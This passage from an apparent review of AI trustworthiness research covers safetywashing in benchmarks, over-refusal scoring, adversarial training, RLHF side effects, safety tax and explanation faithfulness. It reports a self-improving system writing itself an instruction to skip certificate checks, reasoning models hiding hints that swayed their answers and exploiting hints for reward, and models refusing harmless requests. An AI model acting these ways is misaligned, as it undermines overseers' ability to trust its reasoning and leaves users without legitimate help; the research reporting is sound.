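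### Whether safety scores only measure ability

Huang and colleagues found that models that did well on trustworthiness also tended to do well on general tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) considers this kind of overlap a problem because it makes "safetywashing" possible. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety.

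To measure the overlap, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They gave each model one ability score, the weighted sum of its 12 results that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and a negative figure that more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

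| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text settles the matter | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
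| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes about groups in the United States | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the matter | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first four benchmarks behaved like further tests of ability. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40 per cent as low. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track ability more closely than tests of how a model tends to behave, but warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

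The two versions of BBQ questions measure different things. Suppose a text mentions a young man and an old man in a shop, and the question is who stole a watch. If the text doesn't say, a model that names the young man is relying on a stereotype. If the text says that the old man took it, the question mostly tests reading. BBQ includes the clear questions only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, still reported results on them as a measure of safety.

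A scoring rule can have the same effect. Calibration, in the sense used for COMPAS, means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 50 per cent confident and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 per cent confident and is right nine times out of ten. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, gives the first model 0.25 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between accuracy and calibration measured by the Brier score, but only 20.1 per cent when they used a measure of calibration error alone.

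These results partly explain the finding in *TrustLLM*, whose datasets include TruthfulQA and ETHICS. They also show that the categories are unsettled. Huang and colleagues cite MT-Bench as a ranking of usefulness, while Ren and colleagues analyse it as an alignment benchmark.

A score that correlates with capability can still measure something real. Huang and colleagues point out that a model that understands language better rejects stereotypes more reliably, because it has to recognise a stereotype first. If a more capable chatbot invents fewer rights of appeal, the bank's customers are better off, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation matters more to someone deciding which research to fund, since work on a problem that larger models will solve anyway may add little.

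The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Ren and colleagues compared models ranging from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, and almost any test that requires reading will separate those. Among five leading models of similar ability, the same benchmark might reveal differences that have little to do with ability. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

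### Higher scores for refusing

A model can raise its safety score by declining to answer. In *TrustLLM*, refusing counts in a model's favour on eight tasks, spread over five of the six scored dimensions, and counts against it on only one, a test of "exaggerated safety". *DecodingTrust* has a similar feature in its questions about recent events:

Reliability = refusal rate + (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on the questions answered

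A model that refused every question would get full marks. Refusing is often right here, since a model can't know about events after its training, but the formula gives a correct answer no more credit than a refusal. On this part of the benchmark, the small Llama 2 model scored 99.8 and GPT-4 scored 95.6.

Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 57 per cent of the harmless prompts in Huang and colleagues' test. Such tests use requests that sound dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower, but a bank's chatbot might still refuse to tell a customer how to "kill" a standing order. Huang and colleagues conclude that over-refusing models have memorised examples of forbidden requests and haven't learned to recognise what the user intends.

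Suppose 1,000 people write to the bank's chatbot and 10 of them want help with fraud. One model refuses 9 of the 10 and wrongly refuses 20 of the others. A second model refuses all 10 and wrongly refuses 500 of the others. A benchmark that contains only harmful requests scores the first model at 90 per cent and the second at 100 per cent, even though the second refuses about half of the customers with legitimate requests.

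The 57 per cent figure dates from 2024 and comes from a model that is now old, so it is little evidence about current ones. Evaluators have since begun to include over-refusal in their scoring. Raza and colleagues set default targets under which a model should refuse 85 to 95 per cent of unsafe requests and at most 5 per cent of safe ones, which directly penalises over-refusal. The 95 per cent upper limit is harder to defend, because a model that refused every unsafe request would miss the target. That may not matter for rude jokes, but a model could meet the target while helping one in ten people who ask how to make a weapon, which is far too many.

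### From old scorecards to a profile

*DecodingTrust* and *TrustLLM* are now mainly of historical interest. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), which reviews six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, describes them as valuable snapshots of models at one point in time. Neither covers recent models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The framework that Raza and colleagues published in September 2026 is meant for current systems, including agents and models that process images or sound. Its eight dimensions are capability, robustness (which includes reliability), safety (which includes privacy), fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Evaluators convert each result to a band from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent") and report its uncertainty. They also check the benchmark itself for problems such as contamination, where test questions have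 leaked into a model's training data.

Raza and colleagues haven't yet used the framework to score any models, so it doesn't show where the leading ones stand, and old scores are a poor substitute. Current models are much more capable, so they would probably do well on TruthfulQA and ETHICS, but by Ren and colleagues' argument that would be weak evidence of better safety work. Inferring from the 2024 correlation that current models must be more sycophantic would be just as risky, because developers may have since trained them against sycophancy.

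The framework also has some of the older problems. It counts TruthfulQA as a safety test, so a model could reach a higher safety band just by becoming more capable. Its main test of transparency for language models is calibration, which a company can pass without publishing anything about its training data. This test normally requires the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers, which some companies don't release. In that case, the framework marks calibration "not applicable" unless the evaluator asks the model to state its confidence in words. A company can therefore avoid a low mark for transparency by withholding these probabilities.

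Benchmarks become riskier when a system uses them to improve itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites its own instructions. Some tasks in its benchmark used security certificates that nobody had independently verified. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

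### Whether to add the scores up

The overall ranking of models in *DecodingTrust* depends on how the eight rows of its table are weighted. A simple average puts Llama 2 first with 74.7, followed by GPT-3.5 with 72.5 and GPT-4 with 69.2. If the three rows on robustness count double, GPT-3.5 leads with 71.9, followed by GPT-4 with 71.2 and Llama 2 with 70.9. The simple average also lets Llama 2's fairness score make up for its 40.58 in machine ethics, even though it could have earned that fairness score by predicting the same income for everyone.

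A more serious problem with averaging the scores is that their units differ. Ten points of fairness correspond to a gap of 0.1 between groups in predicted incomes, while ten points of privacy correspond to a change in how often a model leaks personal details. An average treats these as equal, though no measurement can show that they are. It also lets a strength in one dimension offset a weakness in another, even though a chatbot's politeness doesn't help a customer whose account details leak.

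The argument for a total score is that people have to choose between models. A bank that buys one of three models has ranked them, so it has used some weights even if it didn't write them down. Writing them down lets others object to them. Raza and colleagues accept this argument for specific decisions. They report a profile of eight separate bands and prescribe no default weights, but they allow an evaluator to calculate a weighted total if the weights are declared before scoring and justified for the intended use. Declaring them first prevents a company from looking at the scores and then choosing weights that put its own model on top.

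The framework also has vetoes, which override the normal bands. If at least 20 per cent of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety band is 0 however well it does elsewhere. If it asks for confirmation before fewer than 80 per cent of high-impact or irreversible actions, its oversight band can't exceed 1. The principle is sound, but the default limits are lenient. An agent with 19 per cent unsafe actions would avoid the safety veto, and the framework's usual bands for failure rates would count that as "adequate".

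A bank can set a minimum score for each dimension that matters to its customers, reject any model that misses one, and combine the scores into a weighted total only to choose among the rest. The bank would have to base these minimums on its own tests, because a model's score for predicting incomes from census-style records is a poor guide to how it will treat a loan applicant.

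## Training for one dimension and measuring the others

Benchmarks compare finished models, so they don't show whether improving one dimension changes the others. For example, making a chatbot more helpful might also make it worse at keeping secrets. To find out, researchers train a model for one property and measure the others before and after. Two sets of these experiments studied image classifiers trained to resist tampering and language models trained on human preferences.

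### Training a classifier to resist small changes

An image classifier gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "ship". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Under the usual rule, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

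Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

minimise, over the weights, the average of: max over permitted changes of loss(picture + change, label)

A common version has five steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and make a small random change to each.
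2. Work out, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it a little in that direction, for example by 2.
3. If any value is now more than 8 from the original, bring it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times.
5. Adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to give the altered pictures their original labels, then start on the next batch.

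The repeated search means each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Researchers then report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under attack.

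### Less accuracy, clearer gradients

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured both figures for attackers of different strengths. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 92.2 per cent.

| Largest change to a colour value | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
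|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 69.9% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 57.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 41.9% | 79.6% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy against the strongest of these attackers by 42 points but lowered clean accuracy by nearly 13. Mixing unaltered pictures into each batch brought clean accuracy back up by about five points but reduced robust accuracy by four. When models had only a few handwritten digits to learn from, adversarial training instead raised clean accuracy, but this benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

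Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the conflict can be unavoidable, using an artificial problem in which a model must predict whether a label is +1 or −1. One strong clue matches the label 95 per cent of the time. There are also many weak clues, say 10,000, each a noisy number with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue predicts the label barely better than chance, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the right sign more than 99 per cent of the time.

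An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can reverse each weak clue's lean of 0.03, which makes the average of the weak clues wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The same attack can't reverse the strong clue, because turning +1 into −1 would take a shift of more than 1. A model can therefore be very accurate by using the weak clues or robust by ignoring them, but not both. If its clean error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A model with 99 per cent clean accuracy thus has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong clue gets 95 per cent on both.

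The same training also made the models' gradients easier for people to interpret, a benefit nobody had aimed for. Tsipras and colleagues plotted each model's gradients, which indicate how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. The plots looked like noise for ordinary models, but for adversarially trained models they followed edges and other features a person would recognise. When the researchers altered a photograph far beyond the usual limit to mislead an adversarially trained model, the result often looked like a real example of another category.

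Their explanation is that people ignore tiny changes in colour, so a model trained to ignore them too has to rely on patterns people can see. Robustness therefore helped interpretability, in the sense of understanding how a model works. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers judged the pictures by eye and called these experiments exploratory. They did not test whether the pictures helped anyone predict a model's mistakes.

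### Cats lose more than cars

A drop in average accuracy can come mostly from a few categories. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured errors separately for each category of CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image in the four categories below.

| Category | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
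|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

The cat class lost the most accuracy and gained the least robustness. Its clean error rose by 23.5 points and its robust error fell by 17 points, while the car class's clean error rose by 4 points and its robust error fell by 66.

Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple theoretical case of two categories, one more varied and so harder to recognise. Training to minimise the average error under attack moves the boundary between them towards the harder category, so the model misclassifies more of that category and less of the easier one. The accuracy gap between the two can therefore grow even when average accuracy hardly changes.

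Fairness here means equal accuracy and equal protection across categories of picture, and mistaking a cat for a dog harms no one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face recognition system could protect some ethnic groups less well than others, but they did not test one. Unlike the bank's problem with self-employed applicants, the gap between picture categories does not come from a shortage of examples, because CIFAR-10 has as many cats as ships.

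Xu and colleagues reduced the disparity between categories by changing the training. They tracked each category's errors, and when a category did much worse than average, they gave its errors more weight and trained the model against larger changes to that category's images. On a dataset of house numbers, all four error rates fell: average clean error from 9.4 to 7.7 per cent, the worst digit's clean error from 19.8 to 12.8, average robust error from 46.4 to 43.9, and the worst digit's robust error from 73.7 to 64.0. On CIFAR-10, the worst category's robust error fell from 82.7 to 69.5 per cent, but average clean error rose from 15.5 to 17.0. Other researchers tried further fixes, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still judged the results unsatisfactory.

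### Whether the conflict is in the data

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued that the categories in real photographs, unlike those in the artificial problem, are well separated. They compared each CIFAR-10 picture with the nearest picture from another category and found that the two always differed by at least 54 out of 255 in some colour value. If an attacker can change each value by at most 8, an altered picture of a cat is still closer to the original than to any picture of a dog in the collection.

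They proved that whenever categories are this far apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. This classifier measures the distance from a picture to the nearest possible member of each category and chooses the closest category. Nobody can build it directly, because it requires every possible picture in each category. The proof also assumes that the gap exists among all pictures, while the measurements cover only those in the datasets. But the proof removes the main reason to think that accuracy and robustness must conflict for such pictures. The proof doesn't apply to the artificial problem, because the random clues of the two labels overlap there.

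Yang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy partly to poor generalisation. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of about 93 per cent on its training pictures but only 44 per cent on new ones. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. On the house-number images, this raised clean accuracy from 91.7 to 93.1 per cent and robust accuracy from 54.2 to 57.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by almost two points, but robust accuracy fell slightly.

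Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this answer. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists for a benchmark, leading models may still get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns and will lose that part when training removes those patterns. The two papers disagree mainly about whether better training can eventually make up for the lost accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6 per cent and a robust accuracy of 75.3 per cent, while the best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5 per cent. When compared with ordinary models of the same design, adversarially trained models had a clean accuracy that was on average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100. Bunzel points out that papers on robustness rarely report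 this comparison, so a company that reads of 84 per cent clean accuracy can't tell whether adversarial training lowered it by two points or ten.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robust accuracy grows with model size and with the amount and quality of data. They predicted that it would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. In a small test, people also scored about 90 per cent on the attacked pictures, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its label. The benchmark still counts the original label as the right answer for those pictures.

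This result also qualifies the proof by Yang and colleagues. Their ideal classifier would answer "horse" and be marked correct, because the altered picture is still closest to a horse in colour values. But closeness in colour values is an imperfect measure of whether two pictures look alike.

### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. It usually has three stages:

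1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the preferred answer from each pair.
2. In reward modelling, a second model learns to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones.
3. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

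The reward model treats the difference between two scores as a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

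### What preference training did to five other measures

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four open models, three from the Pythia family and one Llama, with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. They fine-tuned each model, then applied PPO and DPO to it separately, testing it at every stage. The table gives the average change from the original models to the fully trained ones.

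| Aspect | What the test measures | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The most offensive of five continuations of a provocative sentence | Negligible |
| Stereotypical bias | How often the model agrees with 1,152 stereotyped statements | 150% higher |
| Machine ethics | How often the model fails to call 983 immoral actions wrong | 31% lower (better) |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions | 25% lower |
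| Privacy | How often the model reveals personal details that the user has asked it to protect | 12% higher |

The ethics result corresponds to a fall in missed cases from 56.8 per cent to about 39 per cent. Bias changed more, with the share of stereotypes the models agreed with rising from under 40 per cent to over 80 per cent.

Li and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to the training data. People who want help tend to prefer answers that go along with them, so the models may have learned to agree with whatever the user asserts, including stereotypes. Likewise, a model that learns to comply with the latest request will reveal a phone number when the user asks for it, even if it was told earlier to keep the number private. Most of the increase in bias came from training the models to imitate preferred answers, while most of the privacy leaks came from the later stage of training, which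 compared preferred answers with rejected ones.

The data also explain why toxicity did not change. An automatic detector rated 5.7 per cent of the preferred answers and 8.6 per cent of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Learning to imitate the preferred answers made the models slightly more toxic, and learning to favour them over the rejected ones made the models less toxic again.

Li and colleagues used influence functions to trace the changes to individual training examples. These functions estimate how a model's behaviour would shift if one example counted slightly more. The examples a person would suspect mostly received the expected scores. Li and colleagues suggest removing the most harmful examples, but they did not train new models without them, so this part of the explanation remains untested.

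I think the tests may account for part of the pattern. In the bias test, "yes" means that the model agrees with a stereotype, and it is always the wrong answer. In the ethics test, all 983 actions are immoral, so the right answer is always "yes, this action is wrong". A model that had only become more likely to answer "yes" would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would have shown whether the models had learned to recognise wrongdoing.

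The results do not show that preference training always increases bias. For *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues tested a chat version of Llama 2 that is about as large as the biggest models here. Meta trained it on preferences with additional safety labels. It did very well on privacy and on stereotype bias, which was tested with the same statements used here. Many other things differ between the two experiments, but the contrast is what one would expect if the data, rather than preference training itself, caused the increase in bias. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models trained on such general-purpose comparisons. We can infer little from this about the leading models of 2026, whose developers use much more than one public dataset.

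### Whether safety training costs reasoning ability

Later experiments concern reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a two-stage experiment reported in *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason improved its reasoning but made it less safe. Safety training then restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability. The experiment used two safety datasets, and the one that improved safety more also reduced reasoning ability more, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

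*SAVeR²* (2026) defines this tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems before the training and 74 after, the tax is six points. Comparing two different models would not measure the tax, because they can differ in more than their safety training. For example, *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were generally safer and more truthful than others, but cautioned that the models also differed in their original training data and other respects.

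The loss of safety in the first stage resembles the results for preference training, where developers also rewarded one thing and another got worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning greatly increased bias when nothing in the reward discouraged it. The models also refused harmless questions about ethics more often, but too rarely refused questions they lacked the knowledge to answer.

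Several methods now make models safer with much less loss of ability. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) introduces CRAFT, which uses a model's internal representations in reinforcement learning. Compared with the strongest alternatives, CRAFT made the written reasoning 18.1 per cent safer and the final answers 38.3 per cent safer. Across three mathematics tests and one programming test, it reduced overall performance the least of the safety methods compared, and performance on some difficult problems improved. The paper attributes these improvements to the high-quality reasoning examples used in training.

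The source of the safety examples may matter too. Developers often take them from a larger model, which reasons differently from the model being trained. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instead prompts a model to write its own safe answers and trains it on those. A model with 0.6 billion parameters trained this way became safer than one trained with a common form of reinforcement learning, and it reasoned about as well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic examples much earlier, to the data a model first learns language from, and found only a marginal effect on general abilities.

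Researchers still disagree on whether some safety tax is unavoidable. The 2025 survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, so its definition assumes the answer. It also notes that a slight loss remained after the remedies it reviewed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead links the loss to particular ways of training and testing, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that they conflict. The later experiments favour the second view, but most still showed a small loss, which would also be expected if the tax could be reduced but never eliminated.

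### Three causes of an apparent trade-off

When one dimension improves and another gets worse, the cause may be mathematical necessity, a limit of current methods, or a poor choice of data or measure.

A trade-off is mathematically necessary if no method could do well on both measures with the given data. The standard example is the COMPAS dispute, where fairness measures conflict and someone has to choose which one to give up.

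When a trade-off comes from a limit of current methods, a better system may well exist, but developers don't yet know how to train it. Research can help, and a developer who accepts the trade-off today should check again later.

Poorly chosen training data or tests create a conflict between dimensions that isn't inherent in the task. The training examples reward the wrong behaviour, or the test penalises a model for behaving well. Better examples or a better test would remove the conflict.

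| Result | Most likely cause | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration against equal error rates in COMPAS | Mathematical necessity | The proof covers every method |
| Accuracy against robustness in the artificial problem | Mathematical necessity | The proof covers every classifier, but only for data of that kind |
| Lost accuracy in robust image classifiers | Limit of current methods | Categories are far apart, and dropout improved both figures on one dataset |
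| Larger losses for cats and dogs | Limit of current methods | A change in training reduced the gap |
| The last 10 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Poor measure | The original labels no longer fit the pictures |
| More bias and privacy leaks and less truthfulness after preference training | Poor data | The comparisons reward agreement and compliance |
| Lost reasoning ability after safety training | Limit of current methods | Newer methods lose much less |

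Some of these assignments are less certain than others. Xu and colleagues proved that in their two-category case, minimising the average robust error must hurt the harder category. But the harm is unavoidable only if the developer keeps that goal, and the repair Xu and colleagues proposed worked by changing it.

Part of the lost accuracy in image classifiers may also come from how researchers measure it. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that models often gain accuracy from shortcuts, patterns that hold in the training data but break elsewhere. Test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so shortcuts raise the test score too. The bank model's penalty for applying in December was a shortcut of this kind. Removing it would lower the model's accuracy on the old records and probably raise it the next winter.

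Only a proof can establish that a trade-off between two dimensions is necessary, and the proof's assumptions must hold for the real data. A single system that does well on both measures refutes the claim. Years of failing to build such a system don't settle the question, but they are a good reason for a company not to plan on having one soon.

Suppose the bank trains its chatbot to be more helpful and finds that it now leaks more account details. The bank should check the data and the test first, because that takes little effort. It might find that customers rated answers highly whenever they got what they asked for, and that nobody had included a request about a spouse's account. Adding a few hundred such requests, with refusals marked as the better answer, would take only days. If the leaks continued, the bank could try another training method, and it would have little reason to tell customers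 that a helpful chatbot can't protect their account details.

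## Whether explanations match what the model does

Researchers often judge explanations by how sensible they look, as Tsipras and colleagues did with the gradients of their image classifiers. An explanation can look sensible but be wrong about the model, which matters to anyone who relies on the explanation to check a decision.

### What people want from interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several aims that researchers rarely separate. People may want a reason to trust a model, clues about cause and effect, some assurance that the model will work in new conditions, more information for the person making the decision, or evidence that decisions are fair. According to Lipton, people ask for an interpretation when a model's test score doesn't measure something they care about.

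Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withdrawn the care that kept asthma patients alive. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor reading the model could have caught it, as with the loan model's penalty for December.

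Lipton describes two ways to meet such demands. One is to understand how the model works, which Lipton calls "transparency", although it is interpretability in the machine-learning sense. A person may be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, may understand each input and weight separately, or may know only that the training procedure reliably finds the best solution. The bank's points table with twelve inputs passes the strictest of these tests. A table with 5,000 inputs would fail it even if every row made sense, so Lipton rejects the view that simple types of model are always easier to understand than neural networks. A readable weight can also mislead, since vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model's inputs also show which patients are old.

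The other way is to add an explanation afterwards, such as a sentence of reasons, a picture that highlights part of the input, or a set of similar past cases. LIME also does this, by fitting a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for cases close to one applicant's.

### Why an added explanation can be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can follow instead of adding explanations to models they can't. The usual added explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original everywhere, a lender could use it in place of the original. It must therefore be wrong somewhere. If the two models agree on 90 per cent of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10 per cent.

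The bank could catch those cases by running both models and comparing their answers. An explanation that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is much harder to catch. In Rudin's example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history but does not use race. Because both inputs are correlated with race, an explanation model could use race to imitate the predictions fairly well, and report that a defendant was flagged for being Black. Rudin makes this criticism of ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS and suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions". A tool could just as easily make the opposite error, which could do more damage, by citing age and criminal history to explain the decisions of a model that does use race.

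Rudin's argument is weaker against narrower statements. The bank could tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her debts had been $5,000 lower. It can check this by changing the figure and rerunning the model, so the statement can be exactly true without imitating the model. But the statement doesn't explain how the model works, and other changes to her application might also have reversed the decision.

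### Whether readable models lose accuracy

Lipton defends added explanations on the grounds that they work with any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get one. If an opaque system diagnoses a disease better than a readable one, insisting on the readable one to win doctors' trust could harm patients. An explanation can also be useful without revealing how a model works. For example, a doctor who sees similar past cases beside a diagnosis can compare them with her patient. Lipton adds that human explanations are of the same kind, since a loan officer may reach a decision by one process and explain it by another.

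Lipton cites evidence that colleges have attributed admissions decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reason was often racial or gender discrimination. A developer who trains a system to give explanations that people find acceptable could unintentionally teach it to mislead in the same way.

Rudin argues that readable models do not usually lose accuracy. When the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful columns, such as income and debts, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read its models, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting them improved the predictions significantly. The short rules that matched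 COMPAS also support Rudin's view.

Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and it is strongest for tables of data. Rudin accepts that some field may need a black box, though none of those projects did. Lipton mentions a study of clinical records in which linear models approached a neural network's accuracy only with heavily processed inputs, which were themselves hard to understand. No readable model can hold a conversation, so a bank that wants a chatbot can't choose one.

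For lending, though, the bank can settle the question by building both kinds of model and comparing them on its own applicants. Until it builds a points table, it doesn't know whether using one would lose the four percentage points assumed earlier or none.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Some of the best-known tests of added explanations concern saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) drew maps for a trained network, then replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. They redrew the map at each step.

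The maps from the Gradients and GradCAM methods changed as they should, while those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same throughout. Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, for instance, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map.

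A network stores everything it learns from its training data in its weights, so a map that looks the same with and without those weights can't contain information about what the network learned. Likewise, if the bank replaced its loan model with a lottery and its refusal letters still gave the same reasons, those reasons couldn't explain its decisions.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that such maps look convincing because they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. A person who sees the outline of a bird easily assumes that the network based its output on the bird.

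In a second experiment, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. A network could memorise more than 95 per cent of these labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the digit's shape were relevant to its label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the scrambling test's result depends on the task. It used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object in these pictures, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network, so the 2018 result doesn't prove that the method is useless for every task. But a hospital has no agreed "correct" map for an ordinary scan, so it can't easily tell whether the method is working. Passing either test also rules out only one kind of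 error.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several families of newer techniques, including some that intervene inside a network, can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

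The bank could run a simple version of this check by training a copy of its loan model on shuffled repayment records and using its explanation tool to write refusal letters for both models. If the letters gave much the same reasons, the bank would have no grounds for sending them.

### Written reasoning that omits the reason

Many language models now work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an explanation. It is faithful if it reports what influenced the answer.

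Anthropic tested this in a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises its results and applies much the same method to other models. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that favours a particular option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
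4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The Anthropic study used six kinds of hint, ranging from an expert's opinion to an answer obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly. When training led models to exploit hints for a higher reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

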